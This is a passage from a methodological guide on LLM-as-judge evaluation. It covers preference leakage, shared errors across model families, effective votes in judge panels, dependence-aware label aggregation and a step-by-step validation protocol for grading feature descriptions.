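Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained copies against one another.

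The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives a second percentage, and the score is the average of the two.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it averaged 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. Both pairs with substantial leakage included Gemini. Perhaps Gemini's students had a distinctive style that Gemini favoured and the other judges didn't, while GPT-4o and Llama already judged similarly. As in the two-judge example, the score can't show whether Gemini or the other judge was biased.

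Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Link between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was trained on the judge's output | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

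In the second row, the judge's student wrote the training data for a new student, and most of the bias remained. The two figures are for training the new student on the same prompts and on different ones. For family bias, a model trained on a judge's output can therefore be more closely related to the judge than a model with the same brand name.

The low score in the last row may exaggerate the effect of distance. The judges in that row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker models. A judge that guesses more often gives win rates closer to 50%, which alone would lower the score.

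The judges were poor at recognising their students, with accuracy between 30% and 53% depending on the judge and the format. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the students clearly carried traces of their teachers. The judges favoured their students even though they couldn't reliably recognise them.

Style and layout seem to be important sources of the bias. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed. For Llama and Gemini, each change had a smaller effect, lowering the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%. These results are better evidence of a cause than the regression on predictable text, because Li and colleagues directly changed the answers. However, the rewriting may also have made the answers more similar in quality,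 which would give any judge less reason to prefer one over another.

The leakage score was much lower, at 5.2%, when the judge had only chosen between existing answers for the student to learn from. This is closer to the *SAEVerbalizer* pipeline, where Qwen only selected the training descriptions. It suggests that the risk there is real but probably smaller than if Qwen had written them.

### Judges that favour models with the same mistakes

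Researchers often don't know what a model's training data contained. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, avoid this problem by measuring how similarly two models behave. They give both models the same multiple-choice questions and calculate how much more often the models agree than would be expected from their accuracy alone.

The measure, called CAPA, uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies, assuming that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

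Suppose two models are each right on 60 of 100 questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and choose the same wrong option 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 5.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.413. If both are right on 50 questions and give the same wrong answer on 20, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is (0.70 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) = 0.49. If they give the same wrong answer on only 5 questions, CAPA falls to 0.23, although each model's accuracy is unchanged. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

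Goel and colleagues measured how similar 9 judges were to 39 models on the multiple-choice versions of 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark. The models then answered the same questions in their own words, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation comes from accuracy, since accurate models tend to resemble strong judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

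Shared mistakes alone can raise a related model's scores, even if the judge has no preference for that model's style. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will pass any model that gives it. Changing the layout might reduce preference leakage, but it wouldn't reduce this kind of bias.

The evidence is correlational, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. To test for causation, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The accuracy adjustment is also imperfect because it uses multiple-choice results as a proxy for how well a model answers in its own words.

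### Whether family is the right unit

The developer's name is a reasonable first guide when choosing judges, because models from the same developer often favour each other and the name is usually the only information available. But grouping judges by developer puts GPT-5 with GPT-oss-120B, although they didn't favour each other on HealthBench, and separates GPT-4o from a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's output.

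Models from different companies can also share components. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. They standardised the scores to remove the effects of judge leniency and caption quality. Four of the models contained a Qwen language model, and some of these four came from other developers. When the four judged one another, 9 of the 12 pairings of judge and caption writer showed a preference, the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four models.

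Koyama and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which reused parts of its training data and, in one case, one of its components. This fits the idea that shared material causes the bias. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have different developers and no documented connection, also favoured each other. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the two models share training data or merely have similar preferences.

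For feature descriptions, a researcher can measure each explainer's lift directly, ideally with gold labels for a sample to show which judge is inaccurate. Measuring CAPA on questions with known answers can help the researcher choose the second judge beforehand, since two candidates from different developers may differ greatly in how closely their mistakes match the first judge's.

Choosing judges that make different mistakes may be getting harder. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the trend has continued, two of today's strongest judges from different developers could make more similar mistakes than two weaker models did in 2025.

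## Shared errors: when judges agree and are wrong

Two judges from different developers may pass the same bad descriptions even if neither is biased toward any explainer. Kappa between the judges can't detect these shared errors because it compares their labels only with each other.

In a new example with 1,000 descriptions, 500 match their features according to gold labels. Both judges pass the same 100 descriptions that don't match. Each judge also fails 25 that do match, with no overlap between the two judges.

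| | Judge B: matches | Judge B: does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: matches | 550 | 25 | 575 |
| Judge A: does not match | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| Total | 575 | 425 | 1,000 |

The judges agree on 95% of the descriptions and would agree on 51.1% by chance, so kappa is 0.90, which Landis and Koch call "almost perfect". Yet each judge is wrong on 125 descriptions, or 12.5%, and its kappa with the gold labels is only (0.875 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.75. If an expert settles the 50 disputed descriptions, the 100 that both judges got wrong remain, and these make up 18% of the 550 descriptions that both judges passed.

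Now suppose the judges are exactly as accurate as before but pass two different sets of 100 bad descriptions. They agree on only 750 labels and kappa falls to 0.49, but every mistake now appears as a disagreement that an expert could settle. For yes/no labels, the relationship is:

agreement = 1 − (A's error rate) − (B's error rate) + 2 × (share of items both get wrong)

In the first case, agreement is 1 − 0.125 − 0.125 + 0.20 = 0.95. If the judges' accuracy is fixed, they can agree more only by sharing more mistakes.

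The rate at which two judges disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate, but no useful maximum. When they disagree on 5% of yes/no labels, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 2.5%.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

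Two models that err for unrelated reasons would still choose the same wrong option more often than chance, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key also causes every model that chooses the right answer to be marked wrong for the same choice. But some of the overlap is hard to explain in these ways. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A researcher choosing judges by developer would have counted them as two families.

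Models from the same developer made the same mistakes more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, after adjustment for accuracy and other traits. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On Helm, the regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would make the same mistakes 13.5 points more often than two average models, about six times the effect of a shared developer. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds 5.0 points, slightly less than a shared developer does. How much a shared developer matters therefore depends on the models and questions studied.

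Kim and colleagues also tested how shared mistakes affect grading. They used each developer's most accurate model on Helm as a judge, and marked other models' answers right when they matched the judge's own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. If both are right on 55 and give the same wrong answer on 9, the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. A stronger model that is right on 90 might share 75 right answers and 3 wrong ones with the judge, and would score 78 instead of 90. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and marked down stronger models. A judge that reads an answer with its reasoning might sometimes detect its own mistake, which this test doesn't allow. But the result fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their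 own.

When judges label descriptions "matches" or "does not match", two judges that are both wrong about the same description always agree, because there is only one wrong label. Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong can still choose different answers.

### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much independent information a panel of nine judges contains. The judges came from seven families: two GPT models, two Llama models, and one each from Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one pair, the first sentence says that a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says that she is listening to music. Of 100 people, 93 said that the first sentence leaves the second open, and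 7 said that it implies the second.

The main test used 1,000 of these pairs from the MNLI dataset, each with 100 human labels. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its label differed from the most common human label, then calculated the correlation (φ) between the errors of every two judges. φ is 1 if two judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. It averaged 0.391 across all 36 pairs of judges.

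The number of effective votes comes from a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Averaging the votes of k independent judges divides the variance of a single vote by k. If every two judges' votes have a correlation of φ, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)φ times as large, so the average is only as steady as one of k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Extra judges soon add very little. At φ = 0.391, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391 = 2.56.

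Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets. SNLI has the same task. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more likely of two explanations for a story, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers. The last row of the table gives the accuracy Kohli's simulation predicted for nine judges with the same error patterns but independent mistakes.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
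| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The majority vote was no more accurate than the best judge, though a researcher would need gold labels to know which judge that was. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than the others, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

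Rewording the prompt, reversing the label order or raising the temperature hardly changed the result on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more correlated, which left 1.94 effective votes.

Sharing a family made little difference to how correlated two judges were. The average correlation was 0.436 for judges from the same family and 0.389 for judges from different families, a gap of 0.047. A panel of two therefore has 1.39 effective votes if the judges share a family and 1.44 if they don't. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. But the gap of 0.047 is a rough estimate, because the full panel contained only two same-family pairs, one GPT and one Llama. On RewardBench the gap was 0.109.

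*SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data, found a much larger gap, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of the same-family pairs seem to be one model with different prompts, which would raise the within-family figure. The 21 configurations gave about 2.6 effective votes, but unlike Kohli's panel, this one did better than every individual judge. A panel with few effective votes can therefore still be useful.

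### Were the judges wrong, or were the items ambiguous?

Kohli's items came from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), in which Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected the 100 labels for each item. For MNLI and SNLI, they chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. One item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the 100 people split 50 to 50 on whether the person is "falling to safety". With 100 labels instead of five, the most common answer changed for 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items.

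On items like these, an "error" can be a reasonable minority reading. If people split 51 to 49 and all nine judges give the minority answer, Kohli's method counts nine errors. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge missed, 36 were in the third of items where people disagreed most. On average, 35.3% of people had given the same wrong answer as the panel. The 9.1% figure for unanimous errors therefore shouldn't be applied to clear-cut questions.

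Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had fewer than 2.5 on the AlphaNLI items, which Nie and colleagues didn't select for disagreement, and on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from a vote.

Shared difficulty is a more serious complication, because it can produce correlated errors even when judges have nothing else in common. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and every judge is wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, with mistakes independent between judges within each half. Each judge is then wrong on 30% of items overall, and two judges are both wrong on (0.05² + 0.55²) / 2 = 15.25%, compared with 9% if difficulty didn't vary. This alone gives φ = 0.30, and nine such judges would have 2.7 effective votes.

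Kohli tried to control for difficulty by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so human disagreement accounts for only a small part of the correlation. It also accounted for little of the 22-point gap between the panel's MNLI accuracy and the simulated accuracy of 94%. Sorting items into three levels of disagreement explained 6.8% of the gap, and sorting them into ten explained 13.5%.

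These tests have a weakness because they measure difficulty by whether people disagree. An item can be easy for people but hard for every current model, and the shuffling would treat that as something other than difficulty. A researcher who relies on unanimous labels won't notice the mistake either way, but the cause affects the remedy. If most models find an item hard because the prompt leaves out something they need, supplying it will probably help more than adding a judge.

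Kohli also estimates that a panel of people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI judges. This comparison favours people in two ways. Kohli simulated ten annotators by drawing labels at random from the 100 for each item. This treats annotators as interchangeable, so the result can't represent a real team whose members trained together and picked up the same habits. The correct answer is also whatever most people chose, so a mistake that most people share becomes the gold label and isn't counted against them, as a mistake shared by the models would be.

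The basic result also holds for newer models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 models, on the same three sets of human-labelled items. The 32 judges had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes by Kohli's formula. All 32 missed the most common human answer on 38 of 1,000 MNLI items, 8 SNLI items and 4 AlphaNLI items.

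But they also show that the number of effective votes depends heavily on the definition. When they compared the panel's spread of labels with the full spread of human labels, the 32 judges were as accurate as two to four randomly drawn human labels. When they measured how much the judges' departures from the human labels varied, the equivalent was four to six and a half. The figure of two effective votes is based on how right and wrong answers correlate across judges, and a researcher who wants to capture the range of opinion may get more than that from a panel.

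Li, Yu and Li then compared random panels of nine judges with panels that had at most one judge from each developer. On their measure of variety, the one-per-developer panels scored the same on MNLI (3.38) and slightly higher on SNLI (4.62 against 4.51) and AlphaNLI (4.58 against 4.47). Nine judges picked at random from ten developers' models are already quite mixed, so this comparison understates the difference between a mixed panel and one drawn from a single family.

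### Shared mistakes on checkable facts

Judges also share errors on questions with firmer answers. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in true statements and asked small Llama, Qwen and Gemma judges whether each statement was factual. They counted only false statements that GPT-4o had correctly rejected, so that none was impossible to catch. Of the statements with a changed number, 15.9% were accepted by all three judges, about 3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For changed names, the figure was 3.1%, or 18 times the expected rate.

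When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted text to check each statement against, the number of false statements that all three accepted fell to zero. The task was then fairly easy, because the text directly contradicted the altered detail. On false scientific claims, where the evidence was less tailored to each claim, the number that all three accepted fell from 10 of 190 without a reference to zero with a published abstract. Unanimous mistakes were not rarer among three larger models from the same families, which all accepted 21 of the 190 claims without a reference.

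*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

The record of where a feature was active is the closest thing to a trusted text for checking its description. Judges given only the description and the same few top examples may all lack the evidence they need.

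### Judges that agree with one another more than with the labels

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges of a different design make different mistakes. The tests, run in September and October 2026, compared two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

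Seven of the nine test sets mainly used rating scales. The table gives quadratically weighted kappas for Jev and the three ordinary judges. Where a set had several human raters, the last column compares each one with the average of the others.

| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with the labels | Rater with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
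| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat replies using given facts | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chat replies in a given persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the labels on all seven sets, and this was still true when the Decider replaced Jev. A researcher who had only the first column would in every case have overestimated how well the judges matched people.

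Shared mistakes are only one possible reason that judges agree more with each other than with human labels. If two judges were always right and the human labels were randomly wrong on 15% of balanced yes/no items, the judges would have a kappa of 1.00 with each other and 0.70 with the labels. Such label noise is plausible here because, on four of the six sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the labels better than a typical rater agreed with the other raters.

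The pattern could also arise if all the judges grade more harshly than people do. On the essays, human raters gave a 4 or 5 in 36% of their ratings, while no version of Jev and no ordinary judge gave those marks more than 4.2% of the time. The human raters used the original instructions, while the judges used a rewritten rubric. If the human raters followed a convention that the rubric left out, every judge would miss it, whatever its family or design.

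Rao and Callison-Burch's check of individual mistakes is more telling because it allows for severity. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets, 84 in all, and looked at the three ordinary judges' 252 verdicts on the same items. The ordinary judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of those verdicts. The estimated rate for independent errors was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. For the Decider's confident errors, the judges repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, against an estimated 47.9% for independent errors.

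Even these may not all be mistakes. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch can't tell whether shared training, missing conventions or noisy labels explain the repeats. The Decider's training data included some material labelled by an OpenAI model, so it isn't fully unrelated to the GPT judge. Still, the result is discouraging for someone adding a second judge, because a judge with a different developer and design repeated most of the errors that looked most certain.

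### When agreement is a usable sign of correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) measures how well agreement predicts a correct answer, mostly by looking at one model's agreement with itself. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course asked three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same questions 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

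In every condition, answers that a model gave more consistently were more often right, but the relationship was weak to moderate (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59) and weakest for the largest model. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to reason first, was that consistent in 59% of results, and 28% of those answers were wrong. When nearly every question gets a consistent answer, consistency can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, when two judges have a kappa of 0.90, a researcher has few disagreements to use in finding doubtful items.

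Agreement was also more informative on the mathematics problems, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. One likely reason is that wrong answers can be spread over a thousand numbers on the mathematics problems but only three options on GPQA. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise finds that choosing the most common answer among models can beat a model trained to score each step of a solution, and identifies weakly correlated errors as the decisive condition. Yes/no labels are the least favourable case for agreement because there is only one possible wrong answer.

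Some consistency was unrelated to the content of the answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions.

A final check compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (71%). Chance would produce 38%, given how often each model chose each letter when wrong. The pattern was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 and weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, where chance could explain it. All four models missed the same six questions, though some of the answer keys may be wrong. Ding calls this part exploratory, and the counts are too small to estimate how often the two families share mistakes, but they are enough to show that agreement between GPT and Claude models on a hard question is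 weak grounds for accepting the answer.

### What a second family can catch

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two things that determine how often a pair of judges accepts the same false claim. If the judges wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, then:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

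Choosing a second judge from another family should lower ρ, the correlation between the two judges' errors, but it may also change p₂, the share of false claims the second judge accepts. Suppose two related judges each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. The share that both accept is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8%. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate unrelated judge, with ρ at 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. If the unrelated judge accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5% and most of the benefit is gone. Keeping the related judge but improving it until it accepts only 15%, with ρ still at 0.36, would give 8.1%.

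Gorbett and colleagues measured an effect about this small when they tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets. Besides reading the models' written answers, they trained probes to extract a verdict on each claim from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family. These results are for probes, and written verdicts could differ, but the formula applies to both.

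Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared mistakes without gold labels. The researcher asks each judge about two claims in separate requests. Exactly one of the claims is true, as with "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they share a mistake. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' general tendency to answer "yes", the method caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It can't catch judges that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

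A second family of judges helps more against bias towards a particular generator than against mistakes common to most models. Bias of this kind usually differs between judges, so the researcher can see it when the judges disagree about the gap between two explainers. Votes from other families can also outweigh it. Pombal and colleagues' committee, for example, greatly reduced the advantage that GPT-5 gave its own code. Disagreement doesn't reveal a mistake that most models make, and votes from other families don't outweigh it. If both judges accept "legal documents" for a feature that responds to any formal text, they both raise the pass rate, and a third judge will probably accept it too.

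The damage from shared errors depends on what the researcher reports. If a shared error affects two explainers equally often, a comparison may still rank them correctly, but show too small or too large a gap between them. Every shared error directly affects an absolute figure, such as a claim that 70% of features have accurate descriptions.

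## Combining judges and reporting the check

Kappa does not detect errors that judges share, a comparison between families does not detect errors that affect every explainer alike, and hand labels cover only a sample. A team that grades feature descriptions therefore needs several checks, most of which it has to plan before collecting any labels.

Suppose two explainers, from families A and B, each describe the same 500 features of a subject model, so neither can look better by getting easier ones. The team wants to know which explainer is better and what share of the descriptions match their features.

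### The check, step by step

1. Settle the question and the rubric. The team tries the rubric on a few dozen descriptions that it then leaves out of the results, and writes down the comparison it will report. This stops it from adjusting the wording later until the answer looks right.
2. Choose judges from families other than those of the subject model and the explainers, here Judges C and D. This removes the closest ties, though hidden ones may remain. If only related judges are available, the team can use one from each explainer's family, so that neither explainer has more relatives on the panel.
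3. Have every judge label all 1,000 descriptions. If Judge C graded only one explainer and Judge D only the other, a gap between the explainers could come entirely from one judge's leniency.
4. Hide the authors. The team removes model names, puts all descriptions in the same format, shuffles them and sends each in its own request. This prevents favouritism based on names, but a judge may still respond to a familiar style.
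5. Repeat part of the work. Each judge labels 100 descriptions a second time, and then again with a reworded rubric. Labels that change here measure noise and sensitivity to wording, which the team might otherwise blame on family.
6. Label a random sample by hand. Two people label 100 descriptions from each explainer without seeing the authors or the judges' labels. The sample has to include descriptions on which the judges agree, because no other step can find the mistakes they share.
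7. Report the full table of labels, kappa with its interval, the results for each explainer, and the main conclusion under each judge separately.

The full table shows whether a label is rare and whether one judge is more lenient, both of which affect kappa. If the team bootstraps the interval, it should resample whole features, because each feature here has two descriptions. The team should also record each judge's version and the run dates, because Norman and colleagues warn that providers change the models behind a service, sometimes without notice.

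The last two parts of the report can reveal a problem that a combined score hides. These pass rates are illustrative:

| | Explainer A | Explainer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Judge D | 64% | 65% | −1 point |

Averaging the judges would put explainer A ahead by 3.5 points. The team should instead report that the ranking depends on the judge, and use the hand labels to find out why. If Judge C wrongly passes many more of explainer A's bad descriptions than of explainer B's, Judge C's 8-point gap is probably too large.

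In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) followed several of these steps to study how chatbots respond to users showing signs of psychosis. GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama models wrote 64 responses. The researchers chose Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models as judges because these models had written none of the responses. Two people applied seven yes/no criteria to every response, which gave 448 labels each and a kappa of 0.80 between them. They then settled their disagreements to produce gold labels. The judges' kappas with those labels were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

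The Claude model that wrote some of the responses had also turned the clinical case descriptions into user messages, so it was answering prompts it had worded itself. It was not a judge, but this could have affected how well it did against the other three.

### Two published protocols

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks for deciding whether a judge is fit to use, which they call the "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol". Awuni and colleagues recommend a five-check audit for finding family ties in a panel that compares pairs of answers.

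| | Validation protocol | Family audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement beyond chance | Kappa or alpha as the main figure | – |
| Order of answers | How far the judge favours one position | Share of verdicts that change with the order |
| Repeated runs | At least three | – |
| Range of material | At least two benchmarks, one on preferences and one on correctness | – |
| Family ties | – | Compare judges on the same family's text, and let no family dominate the panel |
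| Familiar text | – | Record how probable each judge finds each answer |
| Choice of panel | – | Report how results change with its members |

The validation protocol's remaining step is to confirm that a judge whose agreement with itself exceeds 0.95 also has a position bias below 0.10 before calling it reliable. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash would fail this check. But a judge can show little position bias on the protocol's measure and still change many verdicts when the order of a pair is swapped, as MiniMax M2.7 did. The audit's measure would detect those changes, so anyone comparing pairs should report both measures. Neither applies to a judge that labels one description at a time.

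The audit is also better at showing whether a result depends on which models judged. Awuni and colleagues used a panel of one judge from each of four families as their reference. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two competitors gave a different outcome in 18.5% of comparisons. The Qwen judge alone differed from the reference in 22.1%, and the Gemma judge alone in 58.3%, though much of Gemma's figure comes from its tendency to pick the first answer.

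Most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study do not release token probabilities, so recording probabilities is mainly practical with open models.

Neither list includes hand labels for the team's own items. The validation protocol relies on public benchmarks, and a judge's rank can change a lot from one benchmark to another, as Llama 3.3 70B's did. A good score on chatbot answers is therefore limited evidence that a judge can grade feature descriptions. For an interpretability team, I would put a hand-labelled sample of its own items ahead of anything on either list.

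### Ways to merge labels

A team needs a single label per description to filter training data or publish a list of features. If it is only comparing explainers, it can leave the judges' labels separate.

Majority vote is the usual way to combine judges, and it works well when they are similarly accurate and make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that Judge A is right on 80% of descriptions, while Judges B and C come from one family, are each right on 70%, and always give the same label. B and C then decide every vote, so the majority is right on 70%, and the team would do better with Judge A alone. In Reese and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the gold labels, against 0.75 for the best judge. That difference is well within sampling error for 448 labels, and by using the vote the researchers didn't need to know in advance which judge was best.

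Dawid–Skene weighting, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, is meant to give better judges more weight without gold labels. It starts from the majority labels, estimates each judge's error rates against them, recalculates the labels with more weight on the judges that seem accurate, and repeats the last two steps until the labels stop changing. The method assumes that judges' errors are independent among items with the same true label.

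In the example, that assumption makes the method fail badly. The majority label is always the one B and C gave, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. If A's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, A matches them on only 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of descriptions, which becomes the estimate of A's accuracy. Knowing the true accuracies wouldn't help. Under independence, a judge's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 1.39 for A and 0.85 for each of B and C, so B and C together still outvote A.

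*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) drops the independence assumption. It uses an Ising model, which has a term for each judge and a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to vote together. In the example, such a model could learn to count B and C as one vote and to follow A when B and C disagree with it.

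In the simpler version, the dependence between each pair of judges is the same whatever the true label. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, with the weights adjusted for that dependence. In the fuller version, the dependence can differ between good and bad items, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the true label. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which two of three judges tend to agree when the true label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. If those two both vote 1 and the third votes 0, the majority label is 1, but the agreement between the two makes 0 more likely.

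They tested the methods on three tasks with judges from four developers. The figures are accuracies.

| Task | Weighted vote, independent errors | Same ties for both labels | Ties differ by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 0.820 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Toxicity | 0.694 | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.737 | 0.806 | 0.801 |

Most of the gain came from allowing for ties between judges at all. These ties were stronger within a developer's models than across developers in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek's models on summaries. On search results, the difference was small for Anthropic's and Meta's models.

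I would use these models cautiously on a small project. Nine judges form 36 pairs, so the fuller version has 72 ties to estimate. More importantly, no reweighting could correct the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, because unanimous votes for a wrong label look the same as unanimous votes for a correct one.

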